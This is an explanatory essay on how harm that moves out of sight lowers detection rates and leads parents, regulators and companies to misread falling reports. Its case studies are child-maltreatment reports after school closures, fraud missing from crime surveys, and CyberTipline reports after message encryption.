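# How moving harmful activity out of sight distorts overseers' judgments of risk

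## What it means for harm to move out of sight

Parents, police forces, regulators and companies see little of the harm they are responsible for preventing, so they depend on reports from others, such as a neighbour's phone call, a hospital record or a complaint. Criminologists call the crimes that never enter the official record the "dark figure" of crime, and statisticians treat the same gap as under-reporting. The gap is most likely to mislead when its size changes. If an activity moves from a public place to a private screen, people may notice fewer of its harms, and those in charge may take the drop in reports as a sign that the activity has become safer. How often this happens matters more now that a person can come to harm in an AI chatbot conversation that nobody else sees.

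Suppose a 14-year-old who used to spend evenings in a park with friends now spends them in a bedroom with a phone. The parent saw little of what happened in the park, but dog walkers, older siblings and other children's parents were around. If somebody got drunk or got hit, there was a fair chance the parent would hear about it by the weekend, and the parent could see a split lip without being told. Now the parent knows exactly where the child is and can knock on the door. But if a stranger messages the child asking for photographs, there are no bystanders to notice, and the parent can't hear the request from outside the room.

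In this example, the parent has gained sight of the person but lost sight of the activity. The parent now knows where the child is and that the child is physically unhurt, but no longer knows what the child is doing, with whom, or what comes of it. A parent who feels better informed than before is therefore only partly right.

Time diaries give a rough measure of the split. *Changing Times Together* (Mullan and Chatzitheochari, 2019) compared British surveys from 2000 and 2015 in which children aged 8 to 16 and their parents separately recorded, in ten-minute slots, where they were and who was with them. The waking time they spent at the same location rose from 347 to 379 minutes a day. All of the increase was what the researchers call alone-together time, when parent and child were in the same place but the child did not record the parent's company. Among children aged 14 to 16, alone-together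 time rose from 104 to 171 minutes a day. In 2015, children were using a device for 32% of their alone-together time, compared with 18% of the time they spent in a parent's company.

The measure has two weaknesses. In 2000 the oldest children filled in an adult diary that did not ask about parents, so the researchers had to count time with any household member aged 15 or over. The 2000 survey also did not record device use, so it is unclear how much of the change came from phones. The University of Warwick's *Mobile devices don’t reduce shared family time, study finds* raises the possibility that parents prefer to have children at home for safety reasons. If so, part of what parents wanted from the change was to keep their children in sight.

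### Harms and reports of harms

An *overseer* is a person or body responsible for preventing harm in an activity it does not itself carry out: the parent in the example, elsewhere a regulator or an AI company. *Exposure* (N) is how much of the activity takes place, counted in people, hours or conversations. For the 14-year-old, evenings will do. The *harm rate* (h) is the number of harms per unit of exposure, whether or not anyone notices them. The *detection rate* (d) is the share of those harms that come to the overseer's notice. *Observed harm* (R, for reports) is the number of harms the overseer learns of. Then

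R = N × h × d

or, in words, reports = exposure × harm rate × detection rate. This is true by arithmetic, since N × h is the number of harms and d is the fraction of them that reach the overseer. Any disagreement has to be about the size of the three factors. The identity does leave out false alarms. A parent who hears about a fight that never happened would need an extra term.

Statisticians use a version that adds chance. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard model, in which events occur at random around some average (N × h in the notation above), each event has some probability of being recorded, and the recorded count varies around the product of that average and that probability. Only the product is visible, so many events with a low chance of being reported can give the same count as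 a few events with a high chance. The paper points out that, without further assumptions, a reporting probability of 1 is always a valid solution, so the counts alone can never rule out that every event was reported. A parent who hears nothing and concludes that nothing happened is assuming a reporting probability of 1, probably without noticing that other values are possible.

Separating how much harm occurs from the share that gets reported requires information from outside the count. Brennan's group ran simulations with 50 data points in which one known factor drove reporting, and they could not tell even whether that factor raised or lowered reporting. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) discusses one remedy, which is to add some records that researchers know to be complete. Tuberculosis statisticians can sometimes find such records, but it is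 hard to think what would serve as a complete record of one teenager's evenings.

### Moving, shrinking and hiding

The child no longer spends evenings in the park. Whether anything has moved depends on how one describes the activity. *Relocation* means the activity moves to another setting, while *reduction* means there is less of the activity or less of its harm. The change is a reduction if the activity is underage drinking and the child no longer drinks, but a relocation if the activity is meeting people out of adults' earshot.

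National figures probably mix activity that has moved out of sight with activity that has stopped. More than 1,200 council-run youth centres in England and Wales, over two thirds of the total, closed between 2011 and 2023, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Social thinning in a digital age* (2025). OnSide's *Generation Isolation Report 2025* (2025) describes young people's social lives in Britain as increasingly digital and often solitary. In the United States, the Institute for Family Studies' *Why Today’s Teens Are Hanging Out Less* (2026) cites government figures showing that socialising among 15- to 24-year-olds had fallen from an hour a day to 35 minutes by 2025. The survey in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) found that a typical American teenager spends about eight hours a day on screen media for entertainment.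 None of these sources tracked whether the hours once spent in parks and youth clubs moved online, and some of that activity has presumably just stopped.

Criminologists have argued about this for decades under the name of displacement. *Defining Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, defines it as the relocation of crime from one place, time, target, offence or tactic to another because of a prevention effort. Displacement can be benign, as when a crackdown removes 100 crimes from one area and 50 appear next door, or malign, when the crimes that reappear are worse or fall on more vulnerable people. Its opposite is diffusion of benefits, where crime also drops in places the police did not target.

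Suppressing an activity in one place does not always push it into another. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports a review of 102 evaluations by Guerette and Bowers, who found displacement in 26% of the 572 instances where evaluators had looked for it and diffusion in 27%. The Center acknowledges that offenders may switch to offences that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud, and that evaluators would then miss the displacement. The best evidence that activities often do not relocate is therefore weakest for relocation out of sight. A teenager leaving a park also differs from an offender avoiding a patrol, so I would use the 26% only as a warning that relocation must be shown case by case.

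Privacy means that others have no access, while secrecy requires someone to hide something. The philosopher Sissela Bok, quoted in Lee's *Bok*, defines keeping a secret as intentionally blocking information from reaching a person. A child with a phone behind a closed bedroom door has privacy but may be hiding nothing, and the same child could have kept secrets in the park, in full view of the dog walkers. Bok adds that secrecy, unlike lying, is not presumed to be wrong. In psychology, *How Do Adolescents Manage Information in the Relationship with Their Parents* similarly separates disclosure, where adolescents tell parents about their lives, from keeping secrets, where they leave things out, and from lying, where they say something false.

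Privacy alone can lower the detection rate. A parent hears less through a closed door even when nobody behind it is hiding anything, and treating the closed door as evidence of concealment is a separate mistake.

### The argument, and what would refute it

With these terms the argument is short.

1. The move lowers the detection rate.
2. Overseers' judgments of risk follow observed harm, and correct too little for the lower detection rate.
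3. Actual harm does not fall as far as observed harm.

Therefore overseers judge the risk lower than it is.

The claim about detection is less obvious than it seems. The park had witnesses but no records like the many a phone keeps. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens and Parents Approach Screen Time* (2024), half of the American parents surveyed said they look through their teenager's phone. GoodTo's *New research reveals how parents and teens approach screen time*, which draws on the same survey, puts the share at 64% among parents of 13- and 14-year-olds. A parent who reads the messages could learn of a larger share of harms than parents ever heard about from others at the park, and premise 1 would then be false for that family. However, the Pew survey asked only whether parents look, so it's unclear how much they find.

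To refute the premise in general, researchers would need to count harms reported by the children themselves in both settings and show that parents knew of at least as large a share in the private one. Detection can be poor even for serious problems. *Characterizing Silence* cites a study by Fox and colleagues in which 22% of adolescents with suicidal thoughts had told nobody. There is no matching figure for a more visible setting such as the park, so this one shows how low detection can be but not how moving out of sight affects it.

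Premise 2 is about psychology, and it would fail if overseers who see less raised their estimates of harm enough to compensate, or raised them too far. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in Bonn that tested a simplified version of the premise. A computer drew six numbers between 50 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed mainly the numbers that agreed with the guess. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it before they could start.

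In one round, the visible numbers were 150, 110, 150 and 110. Two more numbers were hidden, and under the rule both had to be below 100, with an expected value of 70 each. The right estimate was 110, the average of all six numbers with each hidden one counted as 70. The average of the visible numbers alone was 130. The median participant answered 120. In a control group, where the computer displayed a 70 for each hidden number, the median answer was 110.

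In Enke's study, the typical answers of 60% of participants matched either full correction or no correction, so the median of 120 mostly does not reflect people who half-corrected. Feedback on earlier rounds did not help, but an on-screen reminder to think about the unseen numbers cut the neglect by about half. It seems that many people had not thought of the missing numbers. This is closely related to availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily instances come to mind.

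It is uncertain how far this carries over to parents. Enke's participants knew exactly how the computer selected what they saw, which no parent does. But parents have months to think, other parents to talk to, and a strong interest in the answer. The experiment makes premise 2 plausible for a good share of overseers, but it also gives reason to expect that some will correct fully.

Premise 3 follows almost directly from premise 1. If the detection rate drops, observed harm must fall by a larger proportion than actual harm, provided one counts the same kinds of harm before and after. It is stated separately because the usual objection is that the bedroom really is safer, with no traffic and no older boys with vodka. That may well be correct, but the premise can still hold, since harm could fall by half while reports fall by nine tenths. The premise would be refuted if a measure of harm that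 does not depend on the overseer, such as an anonymous survey of children, fell at least as fast as the harm parents hear about. The premise would also matter less if the harms that stay hidden were trivial next to the ones the park produced, because a bare count of them would then mislead.

If all three premises are true, the overseer's judgment of risk drops by more than the risk itself does. Whether that judgment ends up below the true risk depends on where it started. A parent who had been far too frightened of the park might correct too little and still end up nearer the truth than before. The conclusion therefore also requires that the starting judgment was about right or already too low, which is a separate factual claim about each group of overseers.

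### Mistakes, accepted risks and reasons not to look

An overseer may do nothing about a risk without believing that the risk is low. A parent may know well what goes on online and still judge that a 14-year-old should have some freedom. The parent is accepting a known risk, and someone can disagree with that decision without thinking the parent has the facts wrong.

Surveys can distinguish belief from acceptance if they ask about each. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 American teenagers and their parents in autumn 2025 for *What parents say about their teen's AI use*. Among the parents, 51% said their teenager uses chatbots, 18% said their teenager does not, and about three in ten were unsure, while 64% of the teenagers said they use them. The 13-point gap could come entirely from teenagers whose parents were unsure, so it does not show that 13 in 100 parents hold a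 false belief. Parents who are unsure may be easier to inform than parents who are wrong.

About eight in ten parents were comfortable with a teenager using a chatbot to search for information, but only 18% were comfortable with a teenager using one for emotional support or advice. A parent in that 18% whose child confides in a chatbot may know about it. The argument concerns parents who object to such use and wrongly assume that it isn't happening.

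Overseers can also have a motive not to look. A parent who goes through a child's phone may start a row, and then has to deal with whatever they find. Managers face the same temptation. When the head of a company division reports few breaches of the safety rules, headquarters cannot tell from the number whether the division is careful or its head has barely checked.

Giving the overseer a credible estimate of the harm can help tell these states apart. An overseer who was mistaken should revise their judgment, one who knowingly accepted the risk has little to revise, and one with a motive not to look is more likely to avoid the estimate or dispute it. The states can overlap, since people who avoid looking for long enough may come to sincerely believe there is no harm. A reminder like the one in Enke's experiment would probably help these people less, because forgetting isn't their main obstacle.

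## What a fall in reports does and does not show

Overseers who want a credible estimate of harm usually start with reports because they are readily available. Observed harm is the product of exposure, harm rate and detection rate, so fewer reports can mean less activity, safer activity or poorer detection. Detection can worsen enough to hide a large increase in harm.

### Fewer reports, twice the harm

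Take 1,000 children, 40 of whom come to harm in a year. The head of a local youth service hears of half the cases, so 20 reports arrive. Then the children's social life moves onto phones. Harm doubles to 80 cases a year, and the detection rate drops from 0.5 to 0.05:

before: 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 20 reports

after: 1,000 × 0.08 × 0.05 = 4 reports

Reports have fallen by 80% while harm has doubled, and the chart in the youth service's annual review looks excellent.

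These figures are invented, but the relation between them is general. Dividing the second line by the first gives

change in harm = change in reports ÷ change in detection

Here reports fell to a fifth and detection fell to a tenth, and 0.2 ÷ 0.1 is 2. The head of the youth service knows only the 0.2. What the 4 reports imply depends entirely on the number that is missing:

| Detection rate after the move | Harms implied by 4 reports | Compared with 40 before |
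|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | down 80% |
| 0.2 | 20 | down by half |
| 0.1 | 40 | unchanged |
| 0.05 | 80 | doubled |
| 0.01 | 400 | ten times as many |

If the detection rate has fallen to 0.1, it has fallen by the same proportion as reports, and the amount of harm is unchanged. An overseer rarely knows the detection rate but may be able to tell whether it is above or below that point. If reports drop by 80% and nobody can think of a reason why detection would have got even slightly worse, most of the drop probably reflects less harm. If every adult who used to send in reports has lost contact with the children, most of the drop probably reflects worse detection.

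### What two reports can prove

The number of reports also varies by chance. A service that gets 4 a year on average will get 2 in some years and 7 in others. The usual model for this is the Poisson distribution, which applies when events happen independently. The probability of exactly k reports is e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!, where m is the average.

To weigh the evidence using Bayes' rule, the overseer multiplies the prior odds of two possibilities by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed count under one possibility divided by its probability under the other. Suppose 2 reports arrive in a year, and the overseer wants to know whether there were about 40 harms or about 4.

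If the detection rate is known to be 0.5, then 40 harms should produce about 20 reports, and the chance of exactly 2 is about 4 in 10 million. Four harms should produce about 2 reports, and the chance of exactly 2 is 27%. Seeing 2 reports therefore favours 4 harms over 40 by about 657,000 to 1, which is enough to overturn almost any prior belief that there were 40.

If the detection rate is known to be 0.05, 40 harms should produce 2 reports on average, and the chance of getting exactly 2 is 27%. Four harms should produce 0.2 reports on average, and the chance of getting exactly 2 is only 1.6%. The same two reports are now about 16 times as likely if there were 40 harms as if there were 4.

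If the detection rate is unknown, 2 reports fit 40 harms with a detection rate of 0.05 as well as 4 harms with a rate of 0.5, since both predict 2 reports. An overseer who thinks the two rates are equally likely, whatever the level of harm, can average over them. The chance of 2 reports is then 13.5% if there were 40 harms and 14.4% if there were 4. An overseer who began at 50-50 between the two levels of harm would move only to about 51-49 in favour of the lower one. In practice, overseers will have some opinion about the detection rate, and that opinion will mostly determine what they conclude about harm.

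### When silence is evidence of safety

The probability of receiving no reports is e^(−m), where m is the expected number of reports. Receiving none therefore favours 4 harms over 40 by e^(36d) to 1, where d is the detection rate. At a detection rate of 0.5 that is about 66 million to 1. At 0.05 it is 6 to 1, and at 0.005 it is 1.2 to 1, which is very weak evidence.

An absence of reports is good evidence of safety when the overseer would very probably have heard something if things were bad. The rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, gives a limit on how much harm could have gone unreported. If no reports arrive, then with 95% confidence the average number of reports is below 3, so the average number of harms is below 3 divided by the detection rate. For a year without reports, that limit is 6 harms if the detection rate is 0.5, 60 if it is 0.05, and 300 if it is 0.01. A parent who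 would almost certainly hear about a broken arm can be reassured by not hearing of one, but a child might receive many threatening messages without the parent hearing of any.

This assumes that detection is equally good whether there is much harm or little. Sometimes it isn't, for instance when the person doing the harm also frightens the victims into keeping quiet. If 40 such harms come to light at a rate of 0.005, and 4 ordinary ones at a rate of 0.5, then a complete absence of reports is about six times as likely with the 40 as with the 4.

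The conclusion in that example depends entirely on the low detection rate, and an overseer needs a separate reason to believe that something is suppressing reports. An overseer who treats reports as proof of danger and silence as proof of concealment is not using the reports as evidence. If a report would raise the overseer's estimate of the harm, the absence of one must lower it at least slightly, because today's estimate must equal the average of the estimates the overseer might hold tomorrow.

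The Poisson odds are also too extreme for many harms because they come in clusters. One abuser may have a dozen victims who all stay silent or all come forward together, so a run of quiet years is less surprising and less reassuring than the formula implies.

### Hospitals that look harder find more

The same problem is well documented in reverse in medicine, where reported harm rises because detection improves. *Surveillance Bias in Outcomes Reporting* (Haut and Pronovost, 2011) describes this for venous thromboembolism, blood clots that form in the veins, usually of the leg, and can travel to the lungs. Many clots cause no symptoms and are found only by an ultrasound scan. A hospital that scans freely will therefore report more clots than one that scans only patients with symptoms such as a swollen leg, even if its patients are no worse off.

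Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013) tested this on American hospitals in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*. According to HealthDay, they used Medicare claims for 954,926 surgical patients discharged from 2,786 hospitals. Hospitals with higher quality scores gave preventive treatment more often but had higher clot rates, even after adjustment for how sick the patients were. Clot rates also rose with the rate of imaging. A patient who used the published clot rates to choose a hospital might well have picked a worse one.

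Screening can have a very large effect on how many cases doctors find. *Risk of venous thromboembolism in patients with COVID‐19* pooled 66 studies. Doctors found clots in 9.5% of patients in the 52 studies without ultrasound screening and in 40.3% in the 14 with it. Some of that gap may come from doctors screening sicker patients, and results varied considerably between studies. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review, reported clots in 5.5% of patients where doctors scanned only on clinical suspicion, 15.1% where they scanned everyone on day 7, and 20.7% where they scanned twice a week. Each of the two higher figures comes from a single group of patients.

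In the brain-injury review, routine scanning found more clots in the legs but did not reduce the number that reached the lungs, possibly because many of the extra clots would never have done any damage. Better detection can therefore change the kind of cases counted as well as the number, by adding mild ones that nobody would previously have called harms. An overseer who starts searching a child's phone should likewise expect to find far more minor problems, such as swearing, than serious ones, such as grooming.

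### Telling relocation from reduction

Several kinds of evidence from outside the count can help, and all of them can mislead.

- Researchers can ask people directly what has happened to them, whether or not they told anyone. If the survey rate holds steady while reports fall, detection has fallen. The survey has to include the right questions, and people have to be willing to answer them.
- Some harms are too severe to hide, such as deaths and serious injuries. If these hold steady while reports of milder harm collapse, the milder harm has probably gone unseen. That inference fails if the mix of mild and severe harm has changed.
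- A breakdown of reports by sender shows who has gone quiet. A real reduction should thin out reports from everybody, while a loss of detection should hit the people who lost sight of the activity.
- Visibility often changes in one place or company before others, or on a known date. Reports should then fall there and then, by roughly the amount of visibility lost.
- If an activity has relocated, there should be more of it in the new setting. A reduction predicts no such increase.

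The three cases below differ mainly in how much of this evidence exists.

### Child maltreatment reports when schools closed

American teachers are legally required to report suspected child abuse or neglect, and before the pandemic they made more reports than any other group. Florida's schools closed on 16 March 2020. In *Suffering in Silence*, Baron, Goldstein and Wallace (2020) compared the number of maltreatment allegations in Florida that March and April with the number expected in a normal year. There were about 15,000 fewer than expected, a drop of 27%. Schools were open for the first half of March, so the drop after they closed was probably steeper.

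The economists then used detailed data on school districts' staffing and spending to look for the cause. If allegations fell because teachers, nurses and counsellors were not there to report, they should have fallen most where schools had the most resources for noticing trouble. There would be no reason to expect that pattern from a general improvement in family life. The economists concluded that the closures accounted for most of the decline.

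Hardly anyone at the time took the fall in reports as good news. Chalkbeat's *School closures meant 200K child mistreatment allegations went unreported* presented the study in 2020 as evidence of hidden harm, estimating that 200,000 allegations were missing nationwide over two months. This is evidence against the idea that overseers always take fewer reports to mean less harm. But this fall was unusually easy to interpret, because everyone knew when the schools had closed and who had stopped reporting, and most people already expected lockdown to strain families.

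It is harder to estimate how much maltreatment went unseen. Child protection agencies confirm only a minority of the allegations they investigate, so 15,000 missing allegations means far fewer than 15,000 missed cases. Actual maltreatment could also have risen because of stress and unemployment, or fallen because more adults were at home and the government was sending out cheques.

Hospital records offer an independent check, because a badly injured child is likely to reach a hospital whether or not schools are open. The results conflict. *Increased proportion of physical child abuse injuries at a level I pediatric trauma center during the Covid-19 pandemic* (Kovler and colleagues, 2021) reports 8 children with abusive injuries in about a month at one centre, against 4 in the same weeks of 2019 and 3 in 2018. Physical abuse made up 13% of the centre's child trauma patients, up from 4% in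 2019 and 3% in 2018. These numbers are small. If the true average was 3.5 children, the Poisson formula gives a chance of about 1 in 37 of seeing 8 or more. Because hundreds of hospitals could have noticed and written up such a jump, several would see one by luck.

Larger datasets show little sign of a surge. *Hospital Admissions for Abusive Head Trauma at Children's Hospitals During COVID-19* (Maassel and colleagues, 2021) found fewer admissions for abusive head injuries at dozens of American children's hospitals than in previous years. Swedo and colleagues (2020), of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found that emergency department visits connected with abuse and neglect fell, but the share that ended in admission to hospital rose from 2.1% to 3.2%. One would expect roughly this pattern if severe cases continued at about the old rate and milder ones stopped coming in.

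Hospitals and schools also see different children. Victims of abusive head trauma are mostly babies and toddlers, who are too young for teachers to have reported on them. A flat or falling rate of head injuries is therefore weak evidence about neglect of school-age children. The fall in reports was mostly a fall in detection, and the hospital studies make a large increase in severe physical abuse unlikely. We don't know what happened to neglect and milder violence among school-age children.

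The uncertainty continued after the closures. Child Welfare Monitor's *The new Child Maltreatment 2021 Report* questions whether a further decline in the official figures was real. Teachers' share of reports fell from 21% in the 2019 fiscal year to 17.2% in 2020 and 15.4% in 2021, when many pupils were still learning from home for part of the year. Teachers might have made fewer calls, or agencies might have screened out more of those calls before investigating. The federal report does not break down all calls by who made them, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

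### Crime left out of the main count

The Crime Survey for England and Wales has provided an independent check on police figures since the early 1980s. It asks tens of thousands of people a year which crimes they have experienced, so for most offences its estimates include crimes that victims did not report to the police. By these estimates, crime peaked at about 19 million incidents in 1995 and fell to about 6.5 million by the year to June 2015. Home Office ministers said that police reform was working and crime was falling.

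However, the survey's main count left out fraud and computer misuse. Its designers had built it around burglary, theft, vandalism and assault, when few households had a computer and nobody had an online bank account. If somebody in another country emptied a respondent's account, the main count did not change.

The Office for National Statistics added questions on fraud and computer misuse to its main crime survey in October 2015. In the first full year of results, to September 2016, the survey counted 3.6 million frauds and 2.0 million computer misuse offences, such as hacking and viruses. Adding these to the 6.2 million incidents of the kinds already covered nearly doubled measured crime, to 11.8 million. The statisticians warned against reading this as a doubling of actual crime, since the new offences had presumably been happening before the survey counted them. Police records would also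 have missed most of the fraud, because victims reported fewer than one in five cases to the police or to Action Fraud, the national reporting centre.

Total crime fell substantially even when fraud and computer misuse are counted, so the figures do not support the claim that crime simply moved online. If nobody had suffered either offence in 1995, the assumption most favourable to that claim, total crime would have fallen by 38%, from 19 million to 11.8 million, compared with 67% on the old measure. More than half of the decline would therefore remain. Because there was certainly some fraud in 1995, the true fall was larger than 38%.

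There is good reason to think that burglary and car theft declined. The survey measured them in the same way throughout, independently of the police, and cars and houses became harder to break into. It is less clear whether the same offenders switched to fraud. Draining a bank account from abroad takes different skills from stealing a car in Leeds, and the survey collects no information about offenders' careers. There is also no full series for fraud before 2015. The survey had asked separately about bank card fraud since the mid-2000s, and the share of cardholders affected rose towards 2010 and then fell, which does not look like a steady shift from theft to fraud.

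A count of incidents also treats all crimes alike. Many of the fraud victims had lost no money or had been refunded by their bank, while victims of burglary or assault usually suffer harm that a refund cannot undo. Ministers were right that the crimes they measured had fallen, but wrong to describe those crimes as crime in general. They could not know how wrong they were, because a total does not show what has been left out of it.

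### Reports of abuse material as messages became encrypted

The CyberTipline is the American clearinghouse for reports of suspected child sexual exploitation online. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit, runs it and passes reports to police around the world. Nearly all reports come from technology companies, and most concern images and videos of child sexual abuse. US law requires companies to report such material when they become aware of it. Souras (2025), in *Testimony of Yiota Souras*, pointed out to Congress on NCMEC's behalf that the law does not require them to look for it. Each company therefore largely sets its own detection rate.

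Cases can drop out or multiply at several steps between an offence and a useful report. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (Grimm, 2024) distinguishes incidents that are illegal, those a company detects, those it reports, and those that give the police something new to act on. These counts can differ widely. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* states that only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies submitted in 2025 were unique, and that pictures of one child have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over the years. The total number of reports therefore reflects new abuse, images of old abuse still circulating, and the effort companies put into finding either.

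The number of reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Two things had changed. From March 2024, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was the largest source of reports, could bundle many copies of one viral image into a single report. Meta had also begun encrypting Facebook Messenger end to end by default in December 2023, and finished in summer 2024. Only the sender's and recipient's devices can read an end-to-end encrypted message, so Meta can no longer scan its contents in transit.

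NCMEC unbundled the reports to separate the two effects and arrived at 29.2 million incidents for 2024. Bundling therefore accounts for 8.7 million, or 55%, of the 15.7 million fall in reports. The remaining 7 million is a drop of 19%, compared with 43% before unbundling. Souras attributes another 100,000 to 200,000 at most to Meta's decision to stop reporting some images that broke its own rules but did not meet the legal definition.

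The two sides mostly did not address each other's points about the rest of the fall. NCMEC (2025), a summary of the organisation's figures for the year, attributes the lower total to bundling, fewer submissions from some companies and encryption, and rejects the idea that crimes had stopped. Alex Murray, director of threat leadership at Britain's National Crime Agency, told the press that the decline had made children on Facebook "less safe", the NZ Herald reported. Facebook's spokesman replied that bundling had "contributed significantly" to the drop, and Meta (2026), a letter to Senator Grassley, used the same words. Bundling did contribute to the headline drop, but it does not explain the drop of 7 million that remained after NCMEC adjusted for it. No one in the dispute argued that abuse had declined.

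The comparison between companies supports encryption as the main cause. After adjustment for bundling, Facebook's reports fell by about 6.9 million, nearly all of the remaining drop, in the year Messenger was encrypted. But Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and Synchronoss also each sent at least 20% fewer reports, which Souras calls inexplicable and which Messenger's encryption cannot have caused. Since the total fell by only 7 million, other services must have sent more. Companies evidently change how much they search for, or how much they report, for reasons that outsiders cannot see.

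The results by country are more mixed than either account implies. NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* compares the first half of 2024 with the second, by which time the encryption was complete. Referrals about abuse material fell by 24% overall, but among the 199 countries and territories with enough cases to compare, they rose in 88 and fell in 91. They rose 72% in Ukraine and fell 54% in the Philippines. Differences in Messenger use might explain some of this variation, but NCMEC offers no definitive explanation.

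The latest annual total, for 2025, rose slightly to 21.3 million reports, but more than 1.1 million of those came from Amazon's AI division, which had found suspected abuse material in datasets meant for training AI models. Those reports held no usable information about an offender or a victim. Without them, the 2025 total would be about 20.2 million, slightly below that of 2024.

Reports of online enticement, where somebody contacts a child for sexual purposes, rose from 546,000 to 1.4 million. The REPORT Act, passed in 2024, requires companies to report enticement and child sex trafficking, and NCMEC links the increases to this law. The Amazon reports and the extra enticement reports together exceed the total increase in reports since 2024 by about a million, so reports of everything else must have fallen by about that much.

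Meta alone sent nearly 11 million of the year's reports, according to The Washington Times (2026). In its letter to Grassley, Meta described a temporary surge of duplicates in mid-2025 after it expanded scanning on Instagram. It also argued that its high numbers reflect its investment in detection and do not mean the problem is worse on its apps. This argument correctly describes surveillance bias, and by the same reasoning, a low number from an encrypted Messenger would not mean that the problem there is smaller.

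European law has twice provided something close to an experiment. In December 2020 an EU privacy rule began to bar companies from voluntarily scanning private messages. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* records a drop of about 58% in reports concerning EU countries, which lasted until lawmakers passed a temporary exemption. Abuse cannot plausibly have fallen by more than half because of a change in privacy law, so this is a very clear case of falling detection.

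Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, reports that Germany's federal police still received more than 10,000 tips a month after the exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026, slightly fewer than before but within the usual fluctuation. The police had warned of a drastic decline. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would keep scanning on other legal grounds. Reports therefore held up in 2026, when the law changed but several of the largest companies kept scanning, whereas they had collapsed in 2020, when scanning became unlawful. The EU restored the exemption on 23 July 2026 but left out encrypted services (CP24, *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers*, 2026).

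Meister's figures are also a reason not to count each lost report as a child who went without help. Only a little over half of the tips reaching the German police concerned anything criminal under German law. Some of the 7 million reports that disappeared in 2024 would also have concerned nothing criminal, and many others would have been copies of images the police already had. There is good evidence that detection fell, but not of how many children the missing reports would have helped.

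Showing whether the abuse itself continued would take a measure that does not depend on the companies' scanners. Victims' own reports come closest. NCMEC received more than 5,700 directly from victims in 2025, over twice as many as the year before. In Britain, under-18s can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, from the Internet Watch Foundation, which helps run the service, states that reports of blackmail over such images have already passed the total for 2025. These figures make it hard to believe that online exploitation in general is shrinking. But the share of victims who report rises as more teenagers learn that the services exist, and the reports mostly concern blackmail, where the victim knows about the crime. A child whose pictures circulate among strangers in an encrypted chat may never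 find out and so never report it.

Surveys could measure abuse better than reports do. Childlight's *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026) gathers evidence on prevalence in North America, Latin America and the Caribbean, and East Asia and the Pacific. But to test the effect of encryption, researchers would need to have asked comparable groups of young people the same questions before December 2023 and after summer 2024, including which service each approach came through. Even then, they would learn about solicitation and blackmail but almost nothing about how many people trade old images, because the children in those images do not witness the trade.

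## Why judgments follow what comes to mind

An overseer who sees the number of reports fall ought to ask whether the detection rate has changed. According to premise 2, many overseers don't ask, or ask but correct too little. Enke's experiment, which used numbers on a screen, supported this. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested much the same idea with more familiar material, including the reasons a car might not start and the causes of death in the United States.

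### The car that won't start

Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to list what can go wrong with a system, with a branch for each kind of cause. The diagram is safe to rely on only if the list is nearly complete or readers notice what is missing. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe a 1978 experiment in which they tested whether readers notice missing causes.

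College students read that cars sometimes fail to start, delaying a trip by at least a minute. They estimated how many of every 100 such delays came from each cause on a diagram. The full diagram had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a line for "all other problems". For two other groups, the researchers cut the named branches to three. All the students read that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

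Students who saw a full diagram of why a car might fail to start attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to "all other problems". Other students saw the diagram without those three branches. Since removing the branches doesn't make those failures less likely, this second group should have attributed about 46.8% to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14%.

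| Who answered | Branches cut | "All other problems" should have received | It received | Share of the cut branches that moved there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The rest went to the branches that students could still see. The battery's share, for instance, rose from 26% to 43%.

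The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the cuts as the students. The last column suggests the mechanics did better than that, since they moved 41% of the missing share, while students with the same diagram moved 16%. The comparison is rough because only 16 mechanics had the cut diagram and 13 had the full one. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) also reports that knowledgeable people make smaller errors but still don't correct fully.

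Because the answers had to total 100, anyone who forgot the ignition had to assign its share of failures to other causes. The task therefore shows how people divide up a risk but not how large they think it is. In a follow-up study, people with a cut diagram judged a starting failure of any kind to be less likely than people with the full one did. This result matters most for overseers, because a parent who can't think of what might go wrong on a phone may underestimate the total danger as well as misjudge which dangers make it up.

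### Why the missing branches go missing

Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo repeated the experiment with professional managers in 1988 and found the same neglect. It shrank but did not disappear when the managers first had to think of further causes themselves, as we would expect if availability caused it. The phrase "all other problems" brings no specific cause to mind, while "ignition" immediately suggests damp spark plugs.

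Two other explanations reflect less badly on people's judgment. First, categories can be ambiguous. A corroded cable could belong to the battery or to the starting system, so someone who sees only a battery branch may count the cable there. The battery's larger share would then reflect reclassification rather than forgetting. Second, readers may trust that whoever drew the diagram included every important cause, which would make a small figure for "other" reasonable.

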